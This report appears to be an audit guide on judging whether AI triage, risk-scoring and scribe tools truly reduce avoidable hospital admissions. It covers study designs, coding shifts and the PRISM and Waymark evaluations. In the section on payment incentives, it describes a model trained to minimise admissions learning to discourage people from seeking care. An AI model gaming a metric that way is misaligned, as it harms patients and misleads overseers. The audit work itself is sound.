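Suppose that a group of practices had 500 admissions for the listed conditions in the year before a triage tool went live and 560 in the year after, a raw rise of 12%. Over the same period, admissions for the comparison conditions rose from 200 to 210, or 5%. If the listed conditions had risen by 5% too, there would have been 525 admissions. The rise net of the comparison is therefore

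(560 ÷ 500) ÷ (210 ÷ 200) = 1.12 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 1.067, or 6.7%.

To estimate the uncertainty, the auditor can work with the logarithm of this ratio. If admissions are independent events, its standard error is approximately

√(1/500 + 1/560 + 1/200 + 1/210) ≈ 0.116.

Dividing and multiplying 1.067 by e^(1.96 × 0.116) gives a 95% interval of 0.85 to 1.34, so the data are compatible with anything from a 15% fall to a 34% rise. Repeat admissions and differences between practices would widen the interval further.

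The interval for the raw rise is narrower, from a 1% fall to a 26% rise. Adjusting for the comparison conditions removes some bias but adds noise, and most of the noise here comes from those conditions because they have so few admissions. With 2,000 comparison admissions before launch and 2,100 after, the adjusted interval would shrink to between a 7% fall and a 22% rise. Even an unlimited number could not settle the question, since chance also affects the counts of 500 and 560.

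### Choosing a design

Comparison conditions are most useful when the auditor can also compare against practices that do not have the system. The most reliable way to get such practices is a randomised roll-out, in which chance decides which practices receive the system first. The auditor then compares admission rates among everyone registered at the two sets of practices. This comparison assumes that the system in one practice doesn't affect patients at another, and that practices mostly stick to their assignment. It fails if control practices buy a similar tool, or if there are so few practices that one group happens to include most of those in poor areas.

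Randomising software is often practical because a health service can switch it on one general practice at a time. *Implementing Germ Defence digital behaviour change intervention via all primary care practices* describes a trial across general practices in England of a digital tool to reduce respiratory infections. The trial compared consultations per registered patient over 17 weeks, so nobody had to decide who counted as a user.

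A service that has already decided to give every practice the system can still randomise the order in a stepped-wedge trial, where groups of practices start at different times until all of them have it. This suits AI deployments because installation and training usually take months. But most of the data without the system come from early months and most of the data with it from late ones, so the analysis has to compare practices within the same month to separate the system's effect from other changes over time. The analysis can go wrong if practices start out of turn, or if it assumes a constant effect when the effect grows as staff get used to the tool. Model updates are a particular problem because the first practices may use three versions during the trial and the last practices only one.

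An interrupted time series needs no comparison group of practices without the system. The auditor plots monthly admissions over several years, extends the pre-launch trend into the period after launch, and measures how far actual admissions depart from it. This assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the system. Allowing for trends is essential because admissions can change substantially over time. Emergency admissions in England rose by 47% over 15 years, according to *What is the evidence for the management of patients along the pathway*, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made most software launched in that period look harmful.

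Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) say in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* that the design suits interventions with a clearly defined start, and that researchers should decide in advance what kind of change they expect, such as a sudden jump or a gradual one. The design therefore suits software that goes live for everyone on one day, but not a tool that doctors take up gradually over two years. *Analytical methods to assess the impacts of activity-based funding (ABF)* warns that simultaneous reforms and changes in the population can also distort the results. When Harrison and colleagues used this design without comparison conditions, they estimated that the pay scheme had cut admissions by 16.6%, about twice their main estimate. Admissions for the unrewarded conditions had also fallen below their earlier trend, so something other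 than the scheme was probably slowing admissions for both groups.

When only some practices have bought an AI system, the usual design is difference-in-differences. The auditor subtracts the change in admissions at practices without the system from the change at practices with it. This removes the influence of any fixed differences between the two groups, including unmeasured ones, as *Study Designs to Assess Real-World Interventions to Prevent COVID-19* explains. The groups may start at different levels, but the design assumes that their admissions would have followed parallel trends without the system.

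A poorly chosen control group breaks this assumption. Langer, Shaw and Glover (2026), in *Digital health tools and point solutions*, give the example of a vendor that tests a maternity programme for low-risk, commercially insured women against a control group of women on Medicaid, who more often have pregnancy complications. They based their examples on real cases from American insurers.

Auditors commonly test whether the intervention and control trends were parallel before launch, but a reassuring result may be weak evidence. Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026), in *Are We in Control?*, simulated data in which the trends diverged. When the data were noisy and covered 24 time points, half of them before the intervention, the test detected the divergence only about a quarter of the time. Even with 312 time points, it missed about a third of cases. In these simulations, the most robust method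 was to subtract the control series from the intervention series and analyse the difference, using a flexible curve to absorb any drift between them. With few time points, such as the 24 in two years of monthly admissions data, this method could still be very inaccurate when the trends diverged irregularly.

Implausibly large results are another warning sign. Khedmati Morasae, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Local Primary Care Incentive Scheme*, used difference-in-differences to study a scheme that paid GPs in one English city to improve care. Emergency admissions for all causes fell by 19 per 1,000 people relative to a matched population. But the national admission rate for all the ACSCs that Harrison and colleagues studied was only about 12.5 per 1,000 in 2010–11. The scheme may have prevented admissions for other conditions too, and the city's rate may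 have been unusually high, but a fall this large suggests that something else was also changing there.

### Early adopters and patients who take part

The first practices to buy an AI system are unlikely to be typical. Some are well organised and like new technology, while others are desperate because they can't keep up with phone calls. Comparing each practice's admission rate with its own past rate accounts for lasting differences between practices, but not for a recent surge in demand that led a practice to buy the tool, since its admissions might have risen anyway. Practices that have signed up for the same system but are still waiting for it usually make a better control group than those that never wanted it, provided that the most desperate practices did not get it first.

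Patients also select themselves into programmes. Langer and colleagues describe a hypothetical diabetes programme with 1,000 eligible patients. The vendor reaches 300 of them, 200 agree to take part, and only 50 use the service. Those 50 are probably more motivated and easier to reach than the rest, so their admissions are weak evidence of the programme's effect.

Randomised and non-randomised comparisons can give different results, as they did in a trial in Camden, New Jersey. The trial randomised 800 patients to test a programme of intensive support for people with at least two recent hospital stays and two or more chronic conditions. The programme had no significant effect on readmissions within 180 days, according to *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings*. In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*,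 Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) found that patients who participated more had fewer readmissions, and concluded that the main analysis can miss real benefits when many patients hardly take part. That is possible, but participation was not randomised, and patients with a telephone and a stable home may have found it easier both to participate and to stay out of hospital.

### Regression to the mean

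Risk stratification tools, which score patients by their predicted risk of emergency admission, create a further problem because recent admissions usually raise the score. Some high-scoring patients are always at high risk, but others have just had a bad year. Admissions in the second group will tend to fall the next year whatever anyone does (regression to the mean).

Take 1,000 people with heart failure. Each year, 800 of them have a 10% chance of going into hospital and the other 200 have a 50% chance. In the first year, 80 + 100 = 180 people go into hospital, and the tool selects exactly those 180 for regular calls from a nurse. Suppose that the calls achieve nothing. In the second year, the number of selected patients who go into hospital will be about

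80 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.5 = 58.

The vendor can show a 68% fall in admissions among the selected patients. But about 122 of the 820 people the tool did not select are admitted that year, so total admissions are still 180.

Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, notes that evaluators of such programmes rarely mention regression to the mean or estimate its size. Counting everyone with heart failure, as in this example, avoids the problem. So does using a control group selected with the same tool, at the same time and by the same rule, preferably with people assigned to it at random. Matching the control group on age and illness is not enough if its members did not also have an unusually bad year.

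A stepped-wedge trial can show how much care use falls without any help. In the *Hotspotters Project*, a trial of support for people who use a lot of care, participants wait between two and eight months before the programme starts. The researchers expect care use to fall during the wait, and the longer waits should show by how much.

### When everyone gets the system at once

If a health service switches on a triage tool for the whole country on one day, no practices without the tool remain for comparison. The evaluation then has to rely mainly on comparison conditions, as the study of the English pay scheme did. A neighbouring country may also serve as a control. *Association between the 2012 Health and Social Care Act and specialist visits* evaluates an English reform by comparing England with Scotland, which has a similar population and health system but did not adopt the reform. It uses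 Scotland as the main control because Scotland's earlier data were more stable than those for Wales, and repeats the analysis with Wales. However, this method provides only one or two independent comparisons, and an event that affected Scotland alone could distort the result.

Comparing practices that use the tool heavily with those that barely use it brings back the problem of early adopters. It would be better to persuade the service to delay the launch by a few months in some randomly chosen regions.

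Several changes may also begin together in the same practices. Langer and colleagues describe a vendor that credits its heart failure product with reducing readmissions, although at the same time the clinic had started monitoring patients at home, or the insurer had begun to merge readmissions with the original stay in its payment records. If a practice gets a triage tool, two more nurses and longer opening hours at the same time, no statistical method can separate their effects using that practice's admissions. The auditor can estimate only their combined effect, unless other practices received the nurses and longer hours without the tool.

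## When the rate changes but care does not

A well-designed comparison can show that an AI system lowered the avoidable-hospitalisation rate, but not that anyone's health improved. Suppose a health service randomly assigns a triage tool to some of its general practices and finds 10% fewer avoidable admissions among their patients. The tool caused the fall, but hospitals may be treating the same patients without admitting them or recording their illnesses under different codes, and some patients may be ill at home instead.

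### Treating patients without admitting them

An American hospital can keep a patient in a bed overnight and still class them as an outpatient. This is called an observation stay, and it doesn't count as an admission. Neither does an emergency department visit that ends with the patient going home. Hospital care at home, for patients who would otherwise need a ward bed, may count, depending on local recording rules. Software that steers patients towards any of these can lower the rate even if just as many people fall ill.

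Medicare shows how large this effect could be. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, while Medicare Advantage pays a private insurer a fixed monthly sum for each member, which gives the insurer a reason to avoid expensive admissions. In 2018, 70% of Medicare Advantage members had plans that required the insurer's approval for an inpatient stay. *Evaluation of Potentially Avoidable Acute Care Utilization* (Beckman, Frakt and colleagues, 2023) compared 2018 records for 2.7 million Medicare Advantage members and 8.0 million people in traditional Medicare. It counted three kinds of hospital contact for 12 ACSCs, and adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, Medicaid eligibility, illness and county.

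Medicare Advantage members had 6% fewer hospitalisations for these conditions but 2.4 times as many observation stays. They also went home directly from the emergency department more often, by 27% for acute conditions and 60% for chronic ones. Adding all three together, they had 30% more contacts than people in traditional Medicare. The unadjusted figures for urinary tract infections show the pattern:

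| Contacts per 1,000 people | Medicare Advantage | Traditional Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisations | 2.99 | 4.50 |
| Observation stays | 2.03 | 1.07 |
| Emergency visits ending in discharge | 16.52 | 13.93 |
| **Total** | **21.54** | **19.50** |

An auditor who looked only at hospitalisations would credit Medicare Advantage with preventing a third of them, although the total is 10% higher.

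Moving patients between settings can't be the whole explanation, because that would leave the total unchanged. For chronic conditions, adjusted hospitalisations were no lower in Medicare Advantage, so the additional observation stays and emergency visits raised the total. The study also can't show whether the patients who went home should have stayed. For some people with a kidney infection, a few hours of treatment and a prescription may be better than a night on a ward.

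Even the 6% difference depends on how members' risk scores are adjusted. Medicare Advantage insurers record more diagnoses, which makes their members look sicker, so Beckman and colleagues reduced those members' risk scores by 6%. When they reduced the scores by 11% instead, the overall difference in hospitalisations disappeared.

An auditor can detect this kind of shift by counting all acute contacts together and also reporting each type separately. The separate figures matter because mild cases dominate the total. A cautious triage tool could send many worried people to the emergency department and raise the total without making anyone sicker.

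Leaving out one care setting can change the result. *Role of Patient Sorting in Avoidable Hospital Stays* combined hospitalisations and observation stays for five chronic conditions in 2019, and found that the unadjusted rate was 3% lower in Medicare Advantage. That count omits patients who went home from the emergency department, who far outnumbered those with observation stays in the 2018 data. An audit should also include urgent care clinics and hospital care at home wherever records exist.

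### Recording the same illness under a different code

Many avoidable-hospitalisation indicators count an admission only if a listed condition is the principal diagnosis, the main reason for the stay. Suppose a hospital admits 200 people with pneumonia, and 30 of them also show signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its coders would previously have recorded pneumonia as the principal diagnosis for all 200. New coding software proposes sepsis instead for those 30, and the coders agree. The pneumonia count falls by 15%, to 170, although the patients and their care are the same.

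Something similar happened in the United States before hospitals had such software. Between 2003 and 2009, hospitalisations with pneumonia as the principal diagnosis fell by 27.4%, from 5.5 to 4.0 per 1,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Falling pneumonia rates deceiving*. But Lindenauer, Lagu and colleagues (2012), in *Association of diagnostic coding with trends in hospitalizations and mortality*, found that more patients had sepsis or respiratory failure as the principal diagnosis and pneumonia as a secondary one. The fall was smaller when they counted both groups together.

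Children's hospitals show a similar change. *Trends in Hospital Costs and Levels of Services Provided for Children* reports that bronchiolitis, a chest infection in infants, was the principal diagnosis for 45.7% of the patients studied in 2010 and 33.9% in 2019. The share with respiratory failure as the principal diagnosis rose from 0.7% to 11.4%.

AI could speed up such changes. Ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the notes, while coding software searches records for diagnoses that the hospital can bill. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a study of a Texas cancer practice in which scribes increased the number of recorded diagnoses from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, followed 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco. Each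 week, those who adopted scribes saw 0.8 more patients and billed 1.81 more relative value units, the units that determine American doctors' fees. The researchers could not determine how much of the extra billing reflected more care rather than different coding.

The most striking hospital data come from insurers, who have a financial interest in the question. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) examined claims for anaemia caused by blood loss after childbirth. At the hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest, it rose from 4.0% of maternity admissions in spring 2022 to 12.3% in early 2025, while blood transfusions, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. One insurer then audited maternity cases at a hospital system with unusually rapid growth in complex coding and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical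 criteria for the diagnosis. In September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association put the cost of AI-assisted documentation and coding to its insurers at $942 million over two years (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

Hospitals dispute this explanation. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the change partly to new coding guidelines. Analysts at the research company Trilliant, quoted by HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, suggest that doctors used to record too few diagnoses. This could explain part of the rise in recorded anaemia, because the fast-growing hospitals started well below the others, which recorded it in 7.9% of maternity admissions. But the fast-growing hospitals finished well above the others, at 12.3% against 8.2%, and better record-keeping does not easily explain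 the audit's findings. The link to AI remains weak because it rests on the timing.

These studies concern secondary diagnoses and fees. Their most important limitation for an auditor is that none tested whether AI changes the principal diagnosis, which would remove an admission from the numerator. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* notes that little evidence yet links these tools to hospital claims.

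Extra secondary diagnoses can still distort an audit by raising the expected rate. On the earlier Dutch estimate, a rise from 1% to 2% in the share of patients with recorded heart failure would lower the risk-adjusted rate by about 4%, even if nobody's health or care had changed. The risk-adjustment model should therefore use only diagnoses recorded before the AI system's launch.

To check for changes in coding, the auditor can have coders reassign the principal diagnosis for a random sample of admissions, using fixed rules and without knowing the date or whether the patient's practice had the AI system. The sample must include likely substitute diagnoses, such as sepsis, because admissions given those codes no longer count as avoidable. If AI wrote the notes, the coders also need test results, vital signs and treatments, or they may reproduce any exaggerations in the notes.

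An easier check is to widen the definition. *Individual and health system variation in rehospitalizations the year after pneumonia*, for example, also counts patients whose principal diagnosis is sepsis or respiratory failure if pneumonia is a secondary diagnosis. This would bring the 30 patients in the example back into the count. But the wider count could rise artificially if software adds pneumonia to more records as a secondary diagnosis.

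### Influencing who goes to hospital

A triage tool that advises people whether to seek care directly affects admissions. If it wrongly tells them to stay at home, the rate may fall because they never reach a doctor who could admit them. The opposite error can make a harmless tool look dangerous, since some of the people it sends to hospital unnecessarily will be admitted overnight.

The earlier example of the surrogate paradox showed how admissions can fall while harm rises. An auditor can check for this by tracking deaths and how ill patients are on arrival. But average severity is misleading, because it also rises when a tool safely keeps people with mild illness out of hospital.

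Suppose that, without any tool, 1,000 people would go into hospital, 200 of them severely ill on arrival. Tool A arranges safe treatment at home for 200 of the milder patients. Tool B tells 200 of the milder patients to stay at home without treatment. Of these, 140 recover, 50 get worse and arrive at hospital severely ill, and 10 die at home.

| | No tool | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 1,000 | 800 | 850 |
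| Severely ill on arrival | 200 | 200 | 250 |
| Share severely ill | 20% | 25% | 29% |
| Deaths at home | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Both tools lower the rate and raise the share of admitted patients who are severely ill. Only Tool B raises the number who are severely ill, so the auditor should divide that number by the whole exposed population instead of by admissions.

If cases are independent, chance alone would produce a difference as large as 200 severe cases against 250 in two equal-sized groups only about 2% of the time. For 10 deaths against 20, the figure is about 7%. Counting severe cases can therefore reveal a problem earlier than counting deaths, although only death counts can pick up people who never reached hospital.

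Diagnosis codes are a poor measure of severity because the coding may have changed. Measurements from the first hours in hospital, such as oxygen level, blood pressure and breathing rate, are better. The auditor should define "severely ill" before looking at the data, and should include patients whom the hospital treated and sent home.

### Missing people who are ill but not admitted

Some people are less likely than others to go into hospital when equally ill. They may be unable to afford it, live far away or struggle to explain their symptoms in a second language. If an AI system fails these people, their avoidable-hospitalisation rate will rise less than it would for others. Suppose a fault makes 100 more people in each of two groups ill enough to need hospital care. If 90 go into hospital in one group and 60 in the other, the second group will seem to have suffered a third less harm.

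Risk adjustment can hide the problem completely. If a group has always had too few admissions, a model fitted separately to that group's past records will predict too few in future, and the observed rate will match the predicted one.

The best-known example of such a bias in medical AI concerns spending rather than admissions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that selected patients for extra support by predicting their future healthcare costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But health services spent on average about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for support, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses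 than white patients.

The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an audit of its cost predictions would have missed the bias. The researchers found it by comparing scores with direct measures of health, including blood pressure and blood sugar control. They estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

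Admissions may not understate Black patients' illness the way costs do. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at the same level of illness, Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialist appointments but higher costs for emergency visits. Beckman and colleagues also cite research showing that Black and Hispanic Medicare patients have more acute visits for ACSCs. Admissions may therefore understate illness in one group and overstate it in another, so an auditor has to check the direction of the error for each group.

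Auditors need to report the rate by group, for example by ethnicity, language and income, alongside deaths and measures of illness that depend less on hospital use. Language may matter particularly for AI that listens to patients. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 141 British GPs who used AI scribes. About 31% reported more errors in consultations with people whose first language was not English, and 35% reported more errors for patients with complex histories.

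This check is less sensitive for small groups. If a group makes up a tenth of the population and has a similar admission rate, the smallest change the audit can reliably detect in that group is about three times as large as in the whole population.

### What happens when payment or approval depends on the rate

All these problems become more likely once someone benefits from a lower rate. The US government already uses ACSC admissions in rating Medicare Advantage plans. Beckman and colleagues point out that this gives insurers a reason to reduce them. The ratings aren't meaningless, because members of plans with four or five stars had 5% fewer acute contacts of all kinds than members of lower-rated plans. But an insurer could also improve its figures by refusing to approve admissions.

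Since October 2012, Medicare has reduced payments to hospitals whose patients are readmitted unusually often within 30 days of discharge. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues, 2018) compared deaths before and after the government announced the scheme. Deaths within 30 days of discharge increased among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, mainly among those who had not been readmitted. However, the researchers found no significant association between the scheme and deaths within 45 days of the original admission, and called for more research into whether the penalties were responsible.

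An AI developer faces a similar temptation if its fee or regulatory approval depends on reducing admissions. It could raise the threshold at which its tool tells people to go to hospital. This could happen without anyone intending harm, because a model trained to minimise admissions may learn to discourage people from going.

Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically reducing many claims for complex appointments by one billing level unless the notes clearly justified the higher one. They warn of an "arms race" in which doctors use AI to document more and insurers respond with cuts and audits. An auditor comparing records from before and after such a change may mostly be measuring how doctors and insurers reacted to each other.

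It is safer to use the rate to decide when to investigate, and to investigate large falls as well as rises. A health service that wants to pay for performance could reward specific improvements in care and keep admissions as a separate check. The British pay scheme rewarded GPs for recorded care, not for fewer admissions, so the later fall in admissions is more convincing.

### Which checks work when the developer controls the data

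Tracking deaths is the hardest check for a developer to influence, because official registers record them independently. The auditor needs to link those registers to the practices' patient lists rather than the developer's list of users, because the developer could have deleted accounts.

Counting all acute contacts also works if hospitals or an independent insurer supply the records. It is less reliable when the organisation running the AI system is also the insurer. Medicare Advantage insurers report their own members' care, and Beckman and colleagues had to limit their main analysis to contracts whose data had proved reliable when checked against outside sources. These covered only 67% of members. An auditor could ask a sample of hospitals for their records and check whether any contacts are missing from the insurer's data.

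Severity at arrival remains useful when hospital staff or equipment measure it and the auditor can get the original values. A severity score that the developer calculates cannot replace them. Reporting by group works if practices or public bodies hold information on ethnicity and language, but not if the developer supplies only totals or decides which groups to combine.

Blind recoding is the easiest check to undermine, because the developer's software may have written the notes that the coders read. Dai and colleagues recommend comparing recordings of consultations with the signed notes, but GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warns that some AI scribes may not store recordings or transcripts. A health service should therefore require the developer to keep a random sample of recordings, with patients' consent, and give the auditor direct access to them. If there are no recordings, auditors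 can use laboratory results and prescriptions to detect some false diagnoses, but not to check what the patient told the doctor.

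## What happened when deployed algorithms were judged by admissions

Several health services have given practices software that predicts which patients will go to hospital, and researchers have then measured hospital use to see whether the software helped. Most of these studies examined risk stratification tools, which are simpler than much of today's medical AI. The results still show what an auditor can and cannot learn from admissions once an algorithm is in use.

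### A risk score in 32 Welsh practices

*Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reports the PRISMATIC trial, which tested a statistical model called PRISM. The model estimates each patient's chance of an emergency admission in the next year, using 37 variables that include past hospital use, diagnoses, prescriptions and local deprivation. The trial's main outcome was emergency admissions for any diagnosis, so it did not directly test an avoidable-hospitalisation rate.

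The researchers invited all 77 general practices in one South Wales health board, and 32 volunteered. They grouped these into 11 clusters and randomised the order in which the clusters got the software. In this stepped-wedge trial, every practice first served as a control. Staff received two hours of training, a handbook, and support from two local GPs. Each month the software updated patients' risk scores and sorted each practice's patients into four groups: the 80% at lowest risk, the next 15%, the next 4.5% and the top 0.5%. Each practice decided how to use this information. The health service had planned to give practices more access to community care teams, but never did.

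Snooks and colleagues used linked records from February 2013 to September 2014 to count hospital use among 230,099 people registered with the practices. They report that emergency admissions rose by 1%, emergency department attendances by 3%, outpatient visits by 5% and time in hospital by 3% once practices had PRISM. The cost to the health service rose by £76 per patient per year (95% interval £46 to £106), although the software and its support cost 11 pence per patient in the first year. Deaths did not change significantly, with 9.25 per 1,000 patients a year with the tool and 9.58 without it, according to NIHR, the public body that funded the trial.

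### Why the size of the rise is uncertain

NIHR's summary puts the rise in emergency admissions at about 3%, not 1%, but both figures are consistent with the trial's results. After adjustment, patients had 0.005 more emergency admissions per person per year with the tool, which is about 3% of the control average of 0.16. The 1% comes from a logarithmic scale. Because most people have no admissions and a few have many, Snooks and colleagues mainly analysed ln(1 + *y*), where *y* is a person's yearly admission rate. The average of this quantity rose by 0.011, which corresponds to a rise of about 1.1% in 1 + *y*, not in admissions.

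The choice of scale matters even more within the risk groups:

| Risk group | Average yearly admissions without the tool | Adjusted change in yearly admissions | Adjusted change in ln(1 + *y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 80% | 0.06 | +0.002 | +0.006 |
| Next 15% | 0.29 | +0.053 | +0.026 |
| Next 4.5% | 1.07 | −0.035 | +0.061 |
| Top 0.5% | 3.48 | −0.063 | +0.110 |
| Everyone | 0.16 | +0.005 | +0.011 |

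In the two highest-risk groups, admissions fell on the ordinary scale and rose on the logarithmic one. This can happen because the logarithm gives a person's first admission far more weight than their tenth. Suppose one patient has ten admissions without the tool and eight with it, and another has none without it and one with it. Total admissions fall from ten to nine, but the sum of the logarithms rises from 2.40 to 2.89.

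More high-risk patients may therefore have gone into hospital at least once, while the most frequent users went less often. NIHR's figures seem to support this, because 55.4% of the top group had an emergency admission with the tool, compared with 44.7% without it. However, the share of people admitted at least once also depends on how long researchers follow them.

The logarithmic measure has the same weakness. Suppose that 100 people have 16 admissions a year, each of a different person, and that the tool has no effect. Over six months without the tool, eight people go into hospital, each at a yearly rate of two, and the average of ln(1 + *y*) is 0.088. Over the next 12 months with the tool, 16 people go in, each at a yearly rate of one, and the average is 0.111. The measure rises by 0.023, twice the rise in the trial, although the admission rate has not changed.

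Snooks and colleagues say they adjusted for the length of each phase, but this distortion would remain if they only divided admissions by time. Across the whole trial, 7.1% of people had an emergency admission with the tool and 4.7% without it, although the yearly rates were almost identical. One would expect this if practices spent longer, on average, with the tool than without it.

The fall on the ordinary scale doesn't prove that the tool helped the sickest patients either. Their recent admissions had helped to put them in the top groups, so regression to the mean would lower their later rate. Also, of the 1,128 people in the top group whom the researchers observed without the tool, only 897 remained to be observed with it, and those who had died or moved were probably sicker than the rest.

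A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, on the ordinary scale, puts the 95% interval for the overall change between about a 5% fall and an 11% rise. The calculation ignores that mostly the same people appear in both phases, which would narrow the interval, and that patients share practices, which would widen it. The trial is therefore good evidence that PRISM did not greatly reduce emergency admissions, but weaker evidence that it increased them.

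### Accuracy, use and effect

PRISM was reasonably accurate. It gave a patient who later had an emergency admission a higher score than one who did not about 75% of the time, which is similar to other tools of this kind. It underestimated risk among the patients with the highest scores. Even a perfect ranking would prevent admissions only if somebody acted on it and the action worked.

PRISM got little use. Over the trial, 58 staff logged in a total of 260 times, or about eight times per practice. Login counts slightly understate its influence, because most practices printed lists of patients from it. They did so mainly to earn payments under the Quality and Outcomes Framework, whose English version Harrison and colleagues examined in their admissions study.

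The Welsh version paid practices to identify the 0.5% of patients at greatest risk, about 36 people in an average trial practice, and to review and actively manage their care. Practices received the money throughout the trial but did not have to review anyone until they had PRISM. The software and the reviews therefore started together, and the trial cannot separate their effects.

Snooks and colleagues suggest that the package made staff aware of unmet needs and lowered their threshold for sending patients to hospital. This is plausible, because a GP who calls in a frail patient may find them sicker than expected, and NIHR notes that practices had few alternatives to admission. The largest rise on the logarithmic scale was in the top group, which fits this explanation. But the explanation fits the results on the ordinary scale badly, because nearly all the extra admissions came from the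 15% of patients just below the top two groups, few of whom can have been on the lists.

The explanation is harder to test because the trial did not measure how ill patients were on arrival. The extra admissions could mean that staff admitted people unnecessarily or that they found people who needed a hospital bed. A postal survey found better physical health scores with the tool, but only 45% of patients responded and the scores are hard to believe. The lowest-risk group, with an average age of 37, scored worse on physical health than the highest-risk group, with an average age of 70.

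### The follow-up study in England

After the trial, Wales halted its planned roll-out of risk tools. *Emergency admission Predictive RIsk Stratification Models* (Kingston, Snooks and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this saves £220 million a year. Multiplying the paper's extra cost of £72 per patient (the trial paper gives £76) by the roughly three million people in Wales gives almost exactly that figure, so the estimate is no more certain than the trial's result. Kingston and colleagues attribute most of the saving to avoided days in hospital, but patients with the tool spent slightly fewer days there on the ordinary scale, and only the logarithmic measure showed an increase.

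From 2014 to 2017, England committed £480 million to a scheme in which general practices kept registers of high-risk patients and managed their care. More than 95% of practices took part, and most of them used risk tools. According to Snooks and colleagues, a planned national evaluation never took place.

Kingston and colleagues describe PRISMATIC 2, a study that aims to fill this gap. Around 205 local commissioning bodies approved risk tools at different times, so the researchers plan to plot monthly figures from 2010 to 2021 and look for changes after each approval. They will examine emergency admissions initiated by GPs, emergency department visits, intensive care and deaths. They also plan to analyse patients with ACSCs separately. That analysis would come much closer than the Welsh trial to using an avoidable-hospitalisation rate to test a risk tool.

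A second part of the study will test whether GPs changed their admission threshold. It will compare the age, frailty and severity of illness of admitted patients in the two years before and after approval, in about 30 areas that approved a tool in May or June 2014. The control group comes from about ten areas that approved a tool after June 2016 or never did. Practices in the control areas could also join the national payment scheme, so this comparison is more likely than the Welsh trial to separate the tool's effect from that of the payments.

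The study's main weakness is that an approval date is a poor measure of use. The Welsh practices had the software installed but logged in only about eight times each, and an English area could approve a tool that hardly anybody opened. Some practices in the control areas may also have used other tools. The protocol, published in February 2025, contains no results.

### Waymark and the patients who took part

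Waymark, an American company that serves people on Medicaid, reported a much more favourable result in the journal *NEJM Catalyst* in 2024. Its community health workers, pharmacists, therapists and care coordinators help patients with appointments, medicines, food and housing. The evaluation covered 64,278 patients in two Medicaid plans in Virginia and Washington State, according to MedCity News' *New Study Shows That Waymark Reduces ED, Hospital Visits for Medicaid Patients* (2024).

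The evaluation compared "rising-risk" patients, who were likely to need more care, who engaged with Waymark against matched patients who did not. Over six months, the engaged patients had 48.3% fewer avoidable hospitalisations, 20.4% fewer avoidable emergency department visits, and 22.9% fewer hospital and emergency visits of all kinds. Only some of the 64,278 patients were both at rising risk and engaged, so the 48.3% figure is based on fewer people than that total.

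At least three of the five authors work for Waymark, including its chief executive, Rajaie Batniji. Batniji told MedCity News that the company had committed to publishing the results whether or not they were favourable. That is to the company's credit, but it does not make the two groups comparable.

*Optimizing AI solutions for population health in primary care* (Basu, Bermudez-Canete and colleagues, 2025) cites the evaluation as evidence for AI because an AI system listed the patients for the care teams to contact. Sanjay Basu, one of the article's authors, also works for Waymark. The patients in both groups were at rising risk, so if the software identified all of them, the comparison can at best show what the care team achieved, not whether the software chose better than a simpler method would have. Kingston and colleagues note the same problem in most comparative studies of risk tools.

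The comparison may not show the care team's effect either, because patients decided whether to engage. The Camden programme had the same problem, and matching on medical records would not remove it.

In the commentary *Preventing Tomorrow's High-Cost Claims*, Patel, Pollack and Basu (2025) defend the evaluation against a different objection, that regression to the mean produced the result. They analysed records for 13.1 million people on Medicaid. Of those with very high costs in the first half of 2019, 54% fell below the threshold in the second half, but spending on rising-risk patients almost doubled. Regression to the mean is therefore a greater danger for programmes that select people after a costly year. This is a fair point, but it does not answer the objection about who chose to engage.

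Patel and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in Contra Costa County, California, in which similar support reduced avoidable admissions even though only 40% of the people offered it took part. That is better evidence that the care can work. But they describe the reductions in trials of early intervention as "modest but meaningful", whereas a fall of almost half is large, about six times the 8% fall that Harrison and colleagues found after the English pay scheme. Basu and colleagues themselves call for cluster-randomised or stepped-wedge trials of this kind of AI.

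### Comparing two algorithms with the same care team

A later Waymark study, *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing the software itself. It compared two ways of ranking the same kind of patients for the same care service. All but one of its authors work for Waymark.

The study covered 9,266 patients in Washington State, all from the 30% with the highest predicted risk of an emergency department visit or hospitalisation. From May to August 2024, every clinic's care team received a list that ranked patients by risk. In September, one group of clinics switched to a ranking by predicted benefit, an estimate of how much the service would reduce each patient's visits. Staff did not know which algorithm had produced their list.

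Only 20.4% of the patients in the top third of the risk ranking were also in the top third of the benefit ranking. People with several chronic illnesses and many past visits tended to rank higher for risk. Those with newer diagnoses, insurance problems or difficulty taking their medicines as prescribed tended to rank higher for benefit.

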